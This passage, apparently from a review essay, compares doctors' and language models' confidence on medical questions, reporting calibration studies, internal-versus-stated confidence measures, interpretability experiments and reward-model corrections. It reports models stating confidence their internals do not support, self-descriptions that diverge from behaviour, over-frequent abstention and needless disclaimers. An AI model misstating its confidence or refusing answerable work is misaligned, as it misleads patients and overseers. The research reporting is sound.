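|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 63.0% | −10.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 63.4% | 57.3% | −6.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0% | 69.7% | −4.3 |
| Qwen2-72B | 57.8% | 57.7% | −0.1 |
| GPT-4 | 66.0% | 84.1% | +18.1 |
| Gemini | 59.1% | 86.5% | +27.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 48.4% | 80.0% | +31.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.0% | 82.3% | +33.3 |

Omar and colleagues emphasize that the worse models tended to be more confident (a correlation of −0.40). But five of the 12 models weren't overconfident on average. Meta presumably trained the two Llama-3 models on much the same text, yet one was underconfident by 6 points and the other overconfident by 32. Doctors' writing can't explain that difference if both models were trained on the same text.

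Measured confidence also depends on how researchers ask for it. When Tahermazandarani and colleagues asked for a single number with each answer, GPT-4o averaged 90.9% confidence with 78.4% accuracy. It was therefore overconfident by 12.5 points in their test but underconfident by 10.8 in Omar's, although its accuracy was similar on the two different sets of questions. Dividing confidence among four options makes a model consider the alternatives, and considering alternatives also improved GPT-4's calibration in Tian's experiments. Doctors' results may depend on the question too, since the headache study reported overconfidence about single cases but underconfidence about the whole set.

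In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (2026), Boie, Reis and colleagues tested six mostly newer models on MedMCQA, the Indian exam questions that Tahermazandarani's team also used. Each model answered 100 questions in each of 20 specialties, then rated its confidence in each answer from 0 to 100 in a separate step. All six had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.127 or less.

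These errors look small partly because the models were very accurate. If a model's confidence were always 100%, its ECE would equal its share of wrong answers, so a very accurate model can't be very overconfident on average. The last column of the table gives the share of wrong answers for comparison.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | ECE if it always said 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 | 0.089 |
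| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 | 0.114 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 | 0.114 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 | 0.154 |

Gemini 2.5's ratings were hardly better calibrated than if it had rated every answer 100%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's had roughly half the error. GPT-4o had a higher ECE than Gemini, but it also made more mistakes, so the higher ECE doesn't necessarily mean it was worse at judging its own answers.

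The models were best calibrated on questions about skin, with an average ECE of 0.041, and worst on social and preventive medicine, with 0.141. Their accuracy was also highest on skin and lowest on preventive medicine, where they were systematically overconfident. This resembles the hard-easy effect in people and may have the same innocent causes. MedMCQA has been public since 2022, so the models may have seen some of the answers in training, which would make them look more accurate than they would be with a new patient.

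### Confidence on right and wrong answers

Doctors and models are most alike in that their confidence differs little between right and wrong answers. The 12 models in Omar's study averaged 76.1% confidence when right and 74.4% when wrong. The gap was largest for Llama-3-70B, at 5.9 points, while Qwen2-7B was 1.9 points more confident when wrong.

In the headache study by Lakhlifi and colleagues, the median doctor was 4 points more confident when right than when wrong, compared with 1.7 points for the models. The difference between doctors and models is larger than these figures suggest, because the doctors' scale ran only from 50% to 100%. Four points is 8% of that scale, while 1.7 points is less than 2% of the models' scale.

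The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a common measure of discrimination. It gives the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Naderi and colleagues tested 48 models on 300 questions in the style of gastroenterology board exams. Even the best calibrated models (o1-preview, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) had an AUROC of only about 0.6. The certified dermatologists in Helm's study gave the correct diagnosis a higher rating in about 68% of pairs, though that figure excludes ties, which makes it slightly higher than the AUROC would be.

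Some studies report how often a model was confident when it made a serious mistake. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (Shin, Park and colleagues, 2026), three models answered simulated patients' questions about radiology reports and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. The researchers found clinically significant misinformation in 131 answers. Grok 4 had rated its confidence at 8 or higher for all of its answers in this group, GPT-4o mini for 93.8% of its answers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 61.5%.

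A model that rated every answer 9 would also get 100%, so Grok's result doesn't show that it was unusually confident in its mistakes. To judge whether each model's ratings separated right answers from wrong ones, readers would also need to know how often it rated its correct answers 8 or higher. Grok was the most accurate of the three, at 94.9%, so users would have seen fewer errors from it, but its confidence ratings would not have warned them of the serious ones.

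The models also explained medical terms better than they explained uncertainty. They answered 98.1% of the questions about terminology accurately and completely, compared with 82.3% of those in a category called "diagnostic confidence".

### Missing, weak and conflicting evidence

A good doctor becomes less sure when an important fact is missing. To test whether models do too, Tahermazandarani and colleagues added warnings to 500 exam questions. The strongest warning was that the information might be insufficient for a definite diagnosis and that the model should answer cautiously if uncertain. GPT-5's confidence fell only from 80.9% to 79.8%, and GPT-4o's from 90.9% to 89.5%.

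The researchers treat this as a failure to recognize uncertainty. But the warnings changed nothing about the patients, and the models' accuracy stayed about the same, so a well-calibrated model had no reason to lower its confidence. Lowering it just because the prompt sounded doubtful would have been a kind of suggestibility.

In a harder test, the researchers replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-4o chose this option 38% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 37%, Mistral-7B 24%, GPT-5 19% and LLaMA-3-8B 16%. Handler's similar test, which included newer models, produced consistent results.

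However, the questions still contained all the patient's details, and only the correct answer was missing from the options. Rejecting "insufficient information" was therefore reasonable for a model that could work out the answer. "None of the above" would have been a fairer option.

The models also differed in confidence, which abstention rates don't measure. GPT-5 abstained only half as often as GPT-4o, but its average confidence fell by almost 12 points, to 69.1%, when the correct option was removed. It gave a wrong answer with more than 80% confidence on 18.6% of the questions, compared with 42.8% for GPT-4o. LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B became more confident after the removal, reaching 97.0% and 99.8%. GPT-5 therefore expressed some doubt in its confidence score but still answered, so a user who saw only the answer would have missed that doubt.

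Nazzal (2026), in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, varied the evidence across 45 invented patients with memory or thinking problems. For each patient, the model had to decide whether Alzheimer-type decline or depression was the more likely cause. The evidence was strong, moderate or evenly balanced, and the details were clear, conflicting or incomplete. Each case was worded three ways, for a total of 135 trials.

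The main tests used gpt-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025. It was right in 93.5% of the 108 trials that had a correct answer, but its average confidence was 78.4%, so it was underconfident overall. Its confidence did respond to the evidence, rising as the evidence moved away from the borderline and falling by about 4.8 points when details were missing. When asked whether it needed more information, it answered correctly in all 27 trials where the evidence was evenly balanced.

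Conflicting evidence, by contrast, barely lowered the model's confidence. When moderate evidence of Alzheimer-type decline came with signs of depression, gpt-4.1-nano was right in only four of nine trials but averaged 72.8% confidence. The doctors in the headache study were also less accurate but about as confident when a patient had a single warning sign. In both studies, the case contained some evidence of the more serious condition but much that pointed to a milder one. The results closely resemble each other, but the model's results come from just three invented patients, each described in three wordings.

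Nazzal's AUROC of 0.876 for gpt-4.1-nano is far better than Naderi's 0.6, but the model made only seven errors, five of them in that one group. Other models varied widely on the same cases:

- **GPT-5** had an AUROC of 0.919 and an accuracy of 94.4%.
- **gpt-4.1-mini** was slightly more accurate, at 96.3%, but had a lower AUROC of 0.786.
- **gpt-5-nano** had the lowest AUROC, 0.644, and an accuracy of 71.3%.
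- **gpt-5.5** made no errors, so it has no AUROC. Its average confidence was 78.6%, which made it underconfident by about 21 points.

Nazzal and Lakhlifi's team each estimated metacognitive efficiency, which measures how well confidence separates right decisions from wrong ones, relative to the best it could do given the quality of the decisions. A value of 1 means that confidence uses all the information behind the decisions. The estimate was 0.60 for the headache doctors and 0.31 for gpt-4.1-nano. The doctors and the model did different tasks, and the model's seven errors are far too few for a reliable estimate, so these figures are only weak evidence that the doctors made about twice as much use of what they knew when judging their own answers.

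In real consultations, doctors learn about the patient gradually. Ren, Zhan and colleagues imitated this in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) with 583 cases, showing models 1% of each patient's information, then 20%, and so on up to 100%. They compared 27 ways of measuring confidence and found the results unstable. Some methods that relied on stated confidence did better than the alternatives on doctor-patient conversations but worse on exam cases. Nazzal's encouraging result may therefore not hold in a consultation where the patient mentions the crucial symptom last.

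A model can also fail to express doubt by leaving out other possible diagnoses, even if the one it names is correct. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) describes a test with 29 patient cases in which models usually reached the right final diagnosis but did worse at listing a broad range of possible diagnoses and keeping them open. In Bhise's experiment, such a list let a doctor convey uncertainty without losing parents' trust.

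### Telling a model that it is an expert

*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) compared three 2024 models, Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o, with people. The models answered questions on physics, chemistry and biology rather than medicine. The data on people came from a 2008 study by the psychologist Don Moore and the economist Paul Healy, which used different questions.

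The models, like people, tended to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, but their confidence changed less with difficulty than people's did. When GPT-4o gave its confidence along with each answer, it was right on 95.7% of college biology questions and 35.0% of expert-level chemistry questions. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.040 in biology and 0.485 in chemistry. If it was overconfident at every level of confidence on the chemistry questions, its average confidence on them was about 83%.

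The researchers then told the models to play an expert in the subject, a layman or a randomly chosen person. In each role, the model read ten questions and estimated how many it could answer correctly, then answered them in a separate step. The researchers scored the change like this:

overplacement = (confidence − accuracy in the role) − (confidence − accuracy as itself)

Suppose a model scores 6 out of 10 in both roles, but predicts a score of 7 when answering as itself and 9 when answering as an expert. Its overplacement as an expert is (9 − 6) − (7 − 6) = 2 questions, or 20 percentage points.

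All three models overestimated their performance relative to others (overplacement) when playing experts and underestimated it when playing laymen, while their accuracy stayed about the same. Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 Sonnet were also less confident when playing women than when playing men, although gender has no bearing on knowledge. GPT-4o's confidence hardly changed with gender.

This is some of the best evidence that models have learned human ideas about who should sound sure. A model whose training text associates experts with confidence doesn't need specific training to sound confident when it plays an expert. The evidence also fits Ulmer's experiment, in which models expressed more uncertainty when they played a citizen answering a monarch.

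A more charitable interpretation is that a model playing an expert is predicting what a real expert would score, which should be higher than a layman's score. Its mistake would then be failing to play the part when it answers, since playing an expert can't give it an expert's knowledge, and it doesn't convincingly feign ignorance when playing a layman. If so, the model has learned that experts know more, which is true, and not that they hide their doubts.

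Real doctors don't behave much like the model's version of an expert either. Seniority had no detectable effect on confidence in the headache study, and the certified dermatologists in Helm's study were less than half as overconfident as the students. If the models learned to be more confident from text about experts, they may have learned an inaccurate stereotype.

The experiment also suggests that role instructions may have raised models' confidence in the tests on medical questions. Boie's prompts told every model that it was "an experienced physician", and the skin benchmark told its models to act as board-certified dermatologists. Repeating either study without the role would show how much the instructions raised confidence, if at all, and whether Xu's result holds for medicine.

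### Likenesses and differences between doctors and models

These studies don't include GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, the strongest public models at the end of 2026, so the error and abstention rates they report may not apply to those models. Of the newest models they do include, GPT-5.5 was underconfident on Nazzal's cases, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 were among the models that usually answered Handler's unanswerable questions instead of declining.

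The evidence that models share doctors' weakness is strongest for discrimination. It is much weaker for overconfidence, which varies widely between models and with how researchers ask. Models also don't seem to struggle with the same cases as doctors. The table compares results from different tasks, so the numbers in a row are directly comparable only if both groups saw the same cases.

| | Doctors | Models |
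|---|---|---|
| **Average overconfidence** | About 9 points on headache cases (Lakhlifi and colleagues) | From 11 points under (GPT-4o) to 34 over (Mixtral-8×7B) on licensing questions (Omar and colleagues) |
| **Extra confidence when right** | 4 points for the median doctor, on a scale from 50% to 100% (Lakhlifi and colleagues) | 1.7 points on average over 12 models, on a scale from 0% to 100% (Omar and colleagues) |
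| **Confidence on the same skin cases** | 2.65 out of 5 over all diagnoses | 3.0 to 3.2 out of 5 over all diagnoses, for GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview |
| **Mixed evidence** | 58% typically correct with one warning sign, with no significant fall in confidence (Lakhlifi and colleagues) | gpt-4.1-nano 44% correct at 73% confidence in its worst group of cases (Nazzal) |
| **Saying "I don't know"** | Radiology residents skipped 26% to 30% of true-or-false questions in Ravesloot's study | GPT-5 abstained on 19% and GPT-4o on 38% of questions without a correct option (Tahermazandarani and colleagues) |
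| **Expert status** | No detectable effect of seniority on confidence (Lakhlifi and colleagues) | Playing an expert raised confidence but not accuracy in Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o, on science questions (Xu and colleagues) |

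## How to detect uncertainty that a model does not express

A model that gives a confident wrong answer may have no internal uncertainty, much as Croskerry had no doubt when he misdiagnosed the forest ranger. It may also have uncertainty that its wording doesn't show, which would be closer to reluctance. Nobody can tell which from the answer alone, so researchers compare the model's stated confidence with a separate measure of its internal confidence.

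### Three ways to measure internal confidence

The cheapest measure is the probability that a model assigns to its answer. On a multiple-choice question, researchers calculate it from the model's raw scores for the answer letters:

probability of A = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B) + e^(score of C) + e^(score of D))

If a model gives answers A, B, C and D scores of 4, 3, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 70%, 26%, 3% and 1%. Reading these probabilities requires the model to answer only once, but some companies don't reveal them. The method also works badly for free text, because "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" split the probability even though they mean the same thing.

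Repeated samples avoid both problems, at a higher cost. As in Nakkiran's experiments, researchers sample several answers to the same question, then work out what share mean the same as the original answer. For longer answers, Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, take one sentence at a time and have a second model judge whether each new sample contradicts it:

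internal confidence = 1 − (samples that contradict the sentence ÷ all samples)

A sample that never mentions the point counts as agreement here, so the formula can overstate confidence in details that most samples leave out.

The last method trains a classifier on a model's activations. Researchers give the model questions with known answers, record its activations at a fixed point, such as the last token of the question, and label each recording "right" or "wrong" according to the model's answer. They then fit a set of weights, *w*, and a constant, *b*, so that the following score is high for right answers and low for wrong ones:

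score = *w* · *activations* + *b*

A low score from the classifier on a new question means that the model's activations resemble those that came before wrong answers. This method requires access to the model's internals and a set of questions with known answers. The classifier can also pick up information that the model never uses, so its accuracy doesn't prove that doubt affects the model's behaviour.

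*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) compared measures of confidence in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, on 1,000 trivia questions. The model's stated confidence was at the top of the scale 97.7% of the time. Stated confidence had an AUROC (the chance that a correct answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one) of 0.55, compared with 0.70 for a measure based on token probabilities and about 0.8 for a classifier.

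For ten repeated samples the AUROC was 0.999, but Cacioli counted how many samples were correct, which requires knowing the answers. Without them, people can count only how many samples agree. In a separate set of 2,000 questions, all ten samples were wrong on 36.5% of the questions. If the model made the same mistake each time, counting agreement would rank those among its most certain answers.

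### A model that says 95% and agrees with itself half the time

Suppose a model diagnoses a heart attack in a man with chest pain and states 95% confidence. Researchers then ask it the same question ten more times. It answers heart attack five times, aortic dissection four times and a blood clot in the lung once. Its internal confidence in a heart attack is 5 ÷ 10 = 50%, so its stated confidence is 45 percentage points higher.

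The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If the model gave this diagnosis 95% of the time, it would appear five times or fewer in only about one of every 16,000 sets of ten samples. But ten samples are too few for a precise estimate, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 76%.

The gap between stated confidence and agreement across samples also doesn't show which measure is right. To find out, researchers would need to check the model's accuracy on many questions where it states 95% confidence but its sampled answers agree about half the time. If it gets about half of them right, the variation between samples reflected uncertainty that the stated confidence left out. If it gets 95% right, the stated confidence was accurate and the variation was misleading.

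Even when the numbers are uncertain, the samples show what the uncertainty is about. If a doctor saw that four of the ten answers were aortic dissection, they would know which scan to order. But if all ten had been heart attack, this method would have detected no uncertainty, even if the diagnosis was wrong.

### Answer probabilities on medical exams

In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac and colleagues gave nine models 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. Each model chose an answer and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers tested how well this rating and the probability the model assigned to its chosen letter separated right answers from wrong ones. The table gives the AUROC for six of the models, all from 2024 or earlier.

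| Model | Stated confidence | Answer probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 |

Answer probability identified errors better than stated confidence for all nine models. Suppose a hospital had staff review every GPT-4o answer that scored below the best cutoff. The published rates imply that with answer probability, staff would review about 28% of the answers and catch 87% of the errors. With stated confidence, they would review about 38% and catch 74%.

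Answer probabilities can't be read as the chance that an answer is correct either. GPT-4's median answer probability rounded to 100%, as did the best cutoffs for four models, so the useful differences were between very high probabilities. Bentegeac and colleagues also seem to have chosen each cutoff using the same questions they tested it on, which would make both measures look better than they are. On exam questions from mainland China, the AUROC for answer probabilities fell to 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for the smallest Llama model.

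These models had information about their own accuracy that their ratings did not reflect. This may be because training discouraged them from expressing doubt, or because they never learned to turn the information into a number.

### Where stated confidence comes from

When asked for its confidence, a model could work it out then or use an assessment it has already made. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested these two possibilities, mainly on Gemma 3 27B. The researchers showed the model a question, its own answer and a request to rate its confidence, then altered its activations at particular tokens.

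The researchers took activations from a question on which the model had low confidence and used them to replace those at the line break just after its answer to another question. The model's stated confidence in that answer fell, although the question and answer hadn't changed. The line break comes before the request for a rating, and a model processes text in order, so the model had apparently assessed the answer before it reached the request.

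The activations at the line break explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while six measures based on the answer probabilities together explained 10%, so the assessment wasn't simply a copy of those probabilities. If stated confidence usually works this way, an overconfident model's stated confidence may accurately reflect an assessment that is itself too favourable, much as Croskerry's did.

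Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, conclude instead that Qwen2.5-7B contains good information about its accuracy but fails to use it when stating its confidence. They fitted one set of weights to predict how often the model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts, and another to predict its stated confidence. Both predictions worked fairly well, but the two sets of weights had a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

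They also compared the difference in average activations between high and low confidence with the difference between high and low accuracy. The two differences pointed in somewhat similar directions when the model only rated its confidence (a similarity of up to 0.26), but in opposing directions when it solved the problem and rated its confidence together (as low as −0.63). Asking for an answer and a rating at once, as Bentegeac's team did, may therefore make the rating worse.

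Unrelated weights are weaker evidence than they seem, because many of a model's thousands of activations rise and fall together, so two very different sets of weights can make similar predictions. The two teams also asked different questions. Kumaran's team had the model judge a finished answer, whereas Miao and Ungar's confidence prompt had it estimate how likely it was to answer correctly, without letting it answer. Gemma 3 27B had also gone through post-training, while the Qwen model in Miao and Ungar's main analysis had not.

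In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that inflate stated confidence in two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They took questions a model had answered wrongly, replaced the wrong answer in the transcript with the correct one, and asked the model for its confidence again. They focused on cases where confidence dropped sharply after the swap, meaning the model had been much more confident in its own wrong answer than in the correct one.

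In these cases, a small group of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, produced most of the inflation. Cutting 3,000 of the more than 500,000 connections between components removed 74% to 79% of the model's preference for high ratings over low ones. Mostly the same components mattered across different sets of questions, so the inflation doesn't seem to depend on the subject.

Adjusting ten components in Llama-3.2-3B lowered its expected calibration error on trivia from 0.570 to 0.063, and a slightly stronger adjustment lowered it to 0.020. But the stronger adjustment worsened the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). The confidence ratings had probably become better on average but worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Zhao and colleagues studied only finished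 models, so their results don't show which stage of training produced these components.

### Whether models act on their doubts

Internal doubt that affects what a model does is more than a pattern researchers can find in its activations. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 four-option factual questions. They measured the models' confidence, then asked the same questions again with a fifth option, to abstain. Every question had a correct answer, but the instructions warned that some might not and that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

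GPT-4o's answer probabilities were too extreme, so the team first divided the model's scores by 4.1, a number fitted on other questions. (In the earlier example with scores of 4, 3, 1 and 0, this would lower the top probability from 70% to 38%.) GPT-4o then abstained on 56.6% of the questions, mostly those on which it had been less confident in the first round. It was about equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was 77%.

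To test whether confidence affected how often Gemma 3 27B abstained from answering, the researchers added a "high confidence" or "low confidence" pattern to its activations. The model abstained on 28.2% of questions without an added pattern, 66.5% with the strongest low-confidence pattern and 7.0% with the strongest high-confidence one. However, the researchers had built the patterns by comparing questions on which the model strongly preferred answering over abstaining with questions on which it preferred answering only slightly, so the patterns may have represented a tendency to abstain as well as confidence.

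The abstentions were also not very selective. Gemma got 59.2% of its answers right when it answered a third of the questions, and 53.7% right when it answered 93%. If it gave the same answers to that third both times, it got about 51% of the extra questions right, only eight points lower than on the third.

In all four models, stated confidence helped predict abstention even after the researchers accounted for answer probabilities. This fits the other Kumaran study, in which stated confidence reflected a separate assessment. But the two studies differ on where that assessment first appears. In the abstention study, activations just before the answer already predicted much of Gemma's stated confidence. In the other study, activations at that point predicted stated confidence only weakly, and altering them did not change it. The abstention study listed the possible answers, which may have let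 the model assess them before choosing.

GPT-4o was too willing to abstain. When told to answer if it was more than 46% confident, it still abstained on about half of the questions where its confidence was 80%. However, the study excluded a fifth model, Llama-3.1-70B, because it abstained on only 4% of the questions even with the same warnings. A model that abstains so rarely is the most likely to have uncertainty it doesn't express, and the study can't explain its behaviour.

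### Whether hedges reflect internal confidence

A model might use hedges differently from people but still use them consistently. If "perhaps" always came with an internal confidence of 80%, users could learn to read it as 80%. Liu and Cohan tested this in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. For each phrase, they averaged a model's internal confidence across all the sentences where it used the phrase, then checked how well that average predicted the model's confidence when it used the phrase again.

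The predictions were off by an average of 8 to 16 points on new questions from the same set, and 12 to 29 points on a different set. The average for each phrase tended to be higher on sets where the model was more accurate, so the same hedge could mean less doubt on easy questions than on hard ones. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest errors, but their averages also varied least between phrases, which makes prediction easier without making the hedges more useful.

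Most models ranked the phrases fairly consistently from one set to another, but much of this consistency came from sentences with no hedge. When Liu and Cohan excluded those sentences, the average correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. Whether these models hedge is therefore more informative than which hedge they choose. Liu and Cohan instructed the models to hedge when uncertain, so these results may not apply to hedges that models use without being asked.

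### Giving questionnaires to models

Researchers could also ask models the questions they ask doctors. No published study appears to have given a model Gerrity's scales, TAMSAD or any other clinical measure of ambiguity intolerance. *ValueBench* (Ren, Ye and colleagues, 2024) came closest, using questionnaires on the need for closure, a desire for definite answers. A 15-item version, reproduced in *Twin-2K-500* (2025), includes the statement "I don't like situations that are uncertain."

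Models often reply to such statements that they have no feelings, so *ValueBench* turned each statement into a user's request for advice. GPT-4 Turbo then rated from 0 to 10 how far each reply leaned towards "yes". All six models, including GPT-4 Turbo, scored low on discomfort with ambiguity, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they had inherited doctors' discomfort with uncertainty. But a model can advise a user to accept uncertainty and still guess when it doesn't know the answer to a question.

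The scores also may not measure a stable trait. In *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024) compared 17 models on two scales that should agree, discomfort with ambiguity and uncertainty avoidance. The correlation was 0.09 when models rated themselves and −0.17 with the *ValueBench* method. It rose to 0.65 when another model inferred the models' values from their free-form answers. However, that model was trained on questionnaire items and the values they are meant to measure, which may have caused some of the agreement.

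Free-form answers are also hard to score because a cautious tone can look like discomfort with uncertainty. To avoid this confusion, the scoring guide in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) instructs raters to judge whether an answer pushes for one settled solution or accepts leaving questions open, however confident it sounds.

Questionnaires designed for people may be the wrong tool for models. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about things models do, such as refusing too often or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. The models' answers were consistent, but their average correlation with people's ratings of the models' behaviour was only 0.09. A model can learn from text how assistants describe themselves without that description affecting how it answers other questions.

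Questions about a specific task predict a model's behaviour better than questions about its general personality. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han et al., 2026) asked 11 models about their attitude to a task in which they rated their confidence in an answer and then reconsidered it. The models' replies correlated with their behaviour at 0.67 in the same chat and 0.53 in separate chats. Broad personality traits predicted almost none of their behaviour.

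Even this positive result calls for caution, because the researchers varied the instructions and models tended to adopt whatever policy a question described, which could make self-description and behaviour correlate. On a different task, which tested whether models give in to social pressure, the correlation was 0.47 when both were measured in the same chat but disappeared when they were measured in separate chats. On the confidence task, the correlation for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was negative (−0.73).

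### Turning a questionnaire item into a test

A better approach is to test the behaviour that an item describes. One of Gerrity's items is "I always share my uncertainty with my patients." A version for models could work like this:

1. **Find the doubt.** Give the model 500 written cases and sample ten diagnoses for each. Keep the cases where the most common diagnosis appears five to seven times.
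2. **Let a patient ask.** Put each of these cases to the model as a message from a patient who wants to know what is wrong, without mentioning confidence.
3. **Count the silence.** Record how often the reply neither hedges the diagnosis nor mentions another possibility.
4. **Ask directly.** Follow up with "Could it be anything else?" and check whether the model names the diagnoses that appeared in its own samples.

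Suppose a model's ten sampled diagnoses disagree in 100 cases, and it expresses no uncertainty in 80 of them. If it names the alternatives in 70 of those 80 when asked, it can express the uncertainty but usually doesn't without being prompted. If it repeats its first diagnosis instead, the problem is more serious. Cases where all ten samples agree would serve as a control, because a model that mentions alternatives just as often in those is hedging whether or not it is uncertain.

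### Experiments that would separate the causes

A gap between a model's internal and stated confidence doesn't show what caused it. Expert writing, raters and exam-style scoring could each produce such a gap, but each should lead to different results when researchers change the training stage, the audience or the subject.

| What researchers compare | Expert writing is the cause | Raters are the cause | Exam-style scoring is the cause |
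|---|---|---|---|
| Stages of training | The gap exists after pretraining | The gap grows during training on people's choices | The gap grows during training on checkable answers |
| Listener or profession | The model admits less doubt to patients than to colleagues, and less when playing a doctor than when playing a more candid professional | The listener and profession make little difference | The model guesses more when the prompt looks like an exam |
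| Fields with much and little hedging | At equal internal confidence, the model hedges less where experts do | At equal internal confidence, the fields don't differ | At equal internal confidence, the fields don't differ |

Miao and Ungar's results suggest that post-training raises stated confidence, though the comparison is rough. Their pretrained models stated an average confidence of 45% to 67%, depending on the model and questions, while the finished versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B averaged about 88%. The size of the increase is very uncertain because the pretrained Llama averaged 48% on trivia in one of their tests and 24% in another.

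A proper test would give the same questions to the version of Tülu 3 from each training stage. Researchers would need to report internal and stated confidence separately. Training for high reward can make repeated samples agree more, so the gap between the two measures might shrink because internal confidence had risen, even if the model expressed no more uncertainty than before.

Changing the listener requires only a different prompt. Researchers would ask the same medical question as a patient, a fellow doctor and an examiner, and check that the model's sampled answers agreed with one another equally often for each listener. Any difference in stated confidence would then reflect the audience. Changing the profession the model plays gives results that are harder to interpret, because a model that sounds surer as an expert may be following a stereotype. Comparing doctors with weather forecasters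 would help, since a model that had learned from the real habits of both should sound better calibrated as a forecaster.

Comparing fields tests the effect of expert writing most directly. Researchers would first count hedges in the journals and textbooks of several medical specialties, then choose questions from each on which the model's samples agree five to seven times in ten. Suppose the model expresses doubt in 40% of its answers in a specialty where experts hedge a lot and 15% in one where they hedge little. Differences in the model's own uncertainty couldn't easily explain that gap, so expert writing would be the likely explanation, particularly if the pretrained version showed the same gap. The researchers should record only whether an answer expresses any doubt, because Liu and Cohan's results suggest that the same hedge can mean different things in different subjects.

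## How the bias can be corrected

Developers can change the ratings, the scoring or the finished model's confidence without knowing which cause matters most. If changing one training signal makes a model better calibrated, that is evidence the signal was part of the problem.

Expert writing is the hardest cause to correct. Adding admissions of ignorance to the training text might help, but it could also make models too reluctant to answer. Wu's self-doubting models responded "I don't know" more often, including to questions they could answer.

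### Correcting the reward model

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models favour high stated confidence regardless of answer quality. They took nearly 3,000 pairs of answers, one better and one worse, and added made-up confidence ratings of 7 to 10 for high and 0 to 3 for low.

When two copies of the better answer differed only in this rating, a public reward model called ArmoRM preferred the high rating 2,884 times and the low one 89 times. Preferring the high rating is reasonable for a good answer, but ArmoRM also did so for 87% of the worse answers. When the worse answer had the high rating and the better one had the low rating, ArmoRM chose the worse answer 59% of the time, compared with 8% when neither had a rating.

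The researchers tried two corrections, named after PPO, a common algorithm for training an assistant on a reward model's scores. The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on better answers and low confidence on worse ones. In the reward model they corrected, the preference for high confidence fell from 94% to 38% on worse answers. It also fell from 97% to 64% on better answers, so the correction removed some deserved confidence too.

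The second, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the stated confidence before the reward model scores the answer, then adjusts the score, with confidence on a scale from 0 to 1:

reward = score + 2 × (score − running average of scores) × (confidence − 0.5)

Suppose the running average is 2. An answer given with no confidence earns 2 points whether it scores 1 or 3. With full confidence, it earns 4 points if it scores 3 and nothing if it scores 1. High confidence therefore increases the points earned only when the answer scores above the running average.

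These are the results for Llama-3-8B on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers only | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.59 |
| Ordinary reward model | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.58 |
| Ordinary reward model, with requests for confidence | 77.5% | 0.222 | 0.51 |
| PPO-M | 77.1% | 0.121 | 0.56 |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 0.046 | 0.58 |

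The third and fourth rows are the most useful to compare because both models practised stating their confidence during training and only the reward model differed. The biased reward model worsened calibration and made stated confidence almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, while the corrected one cut calibration error by nearly half. A biased reward model can therefore cause overconfidence, although the experiment doesn't show whether the bias began with the raters.

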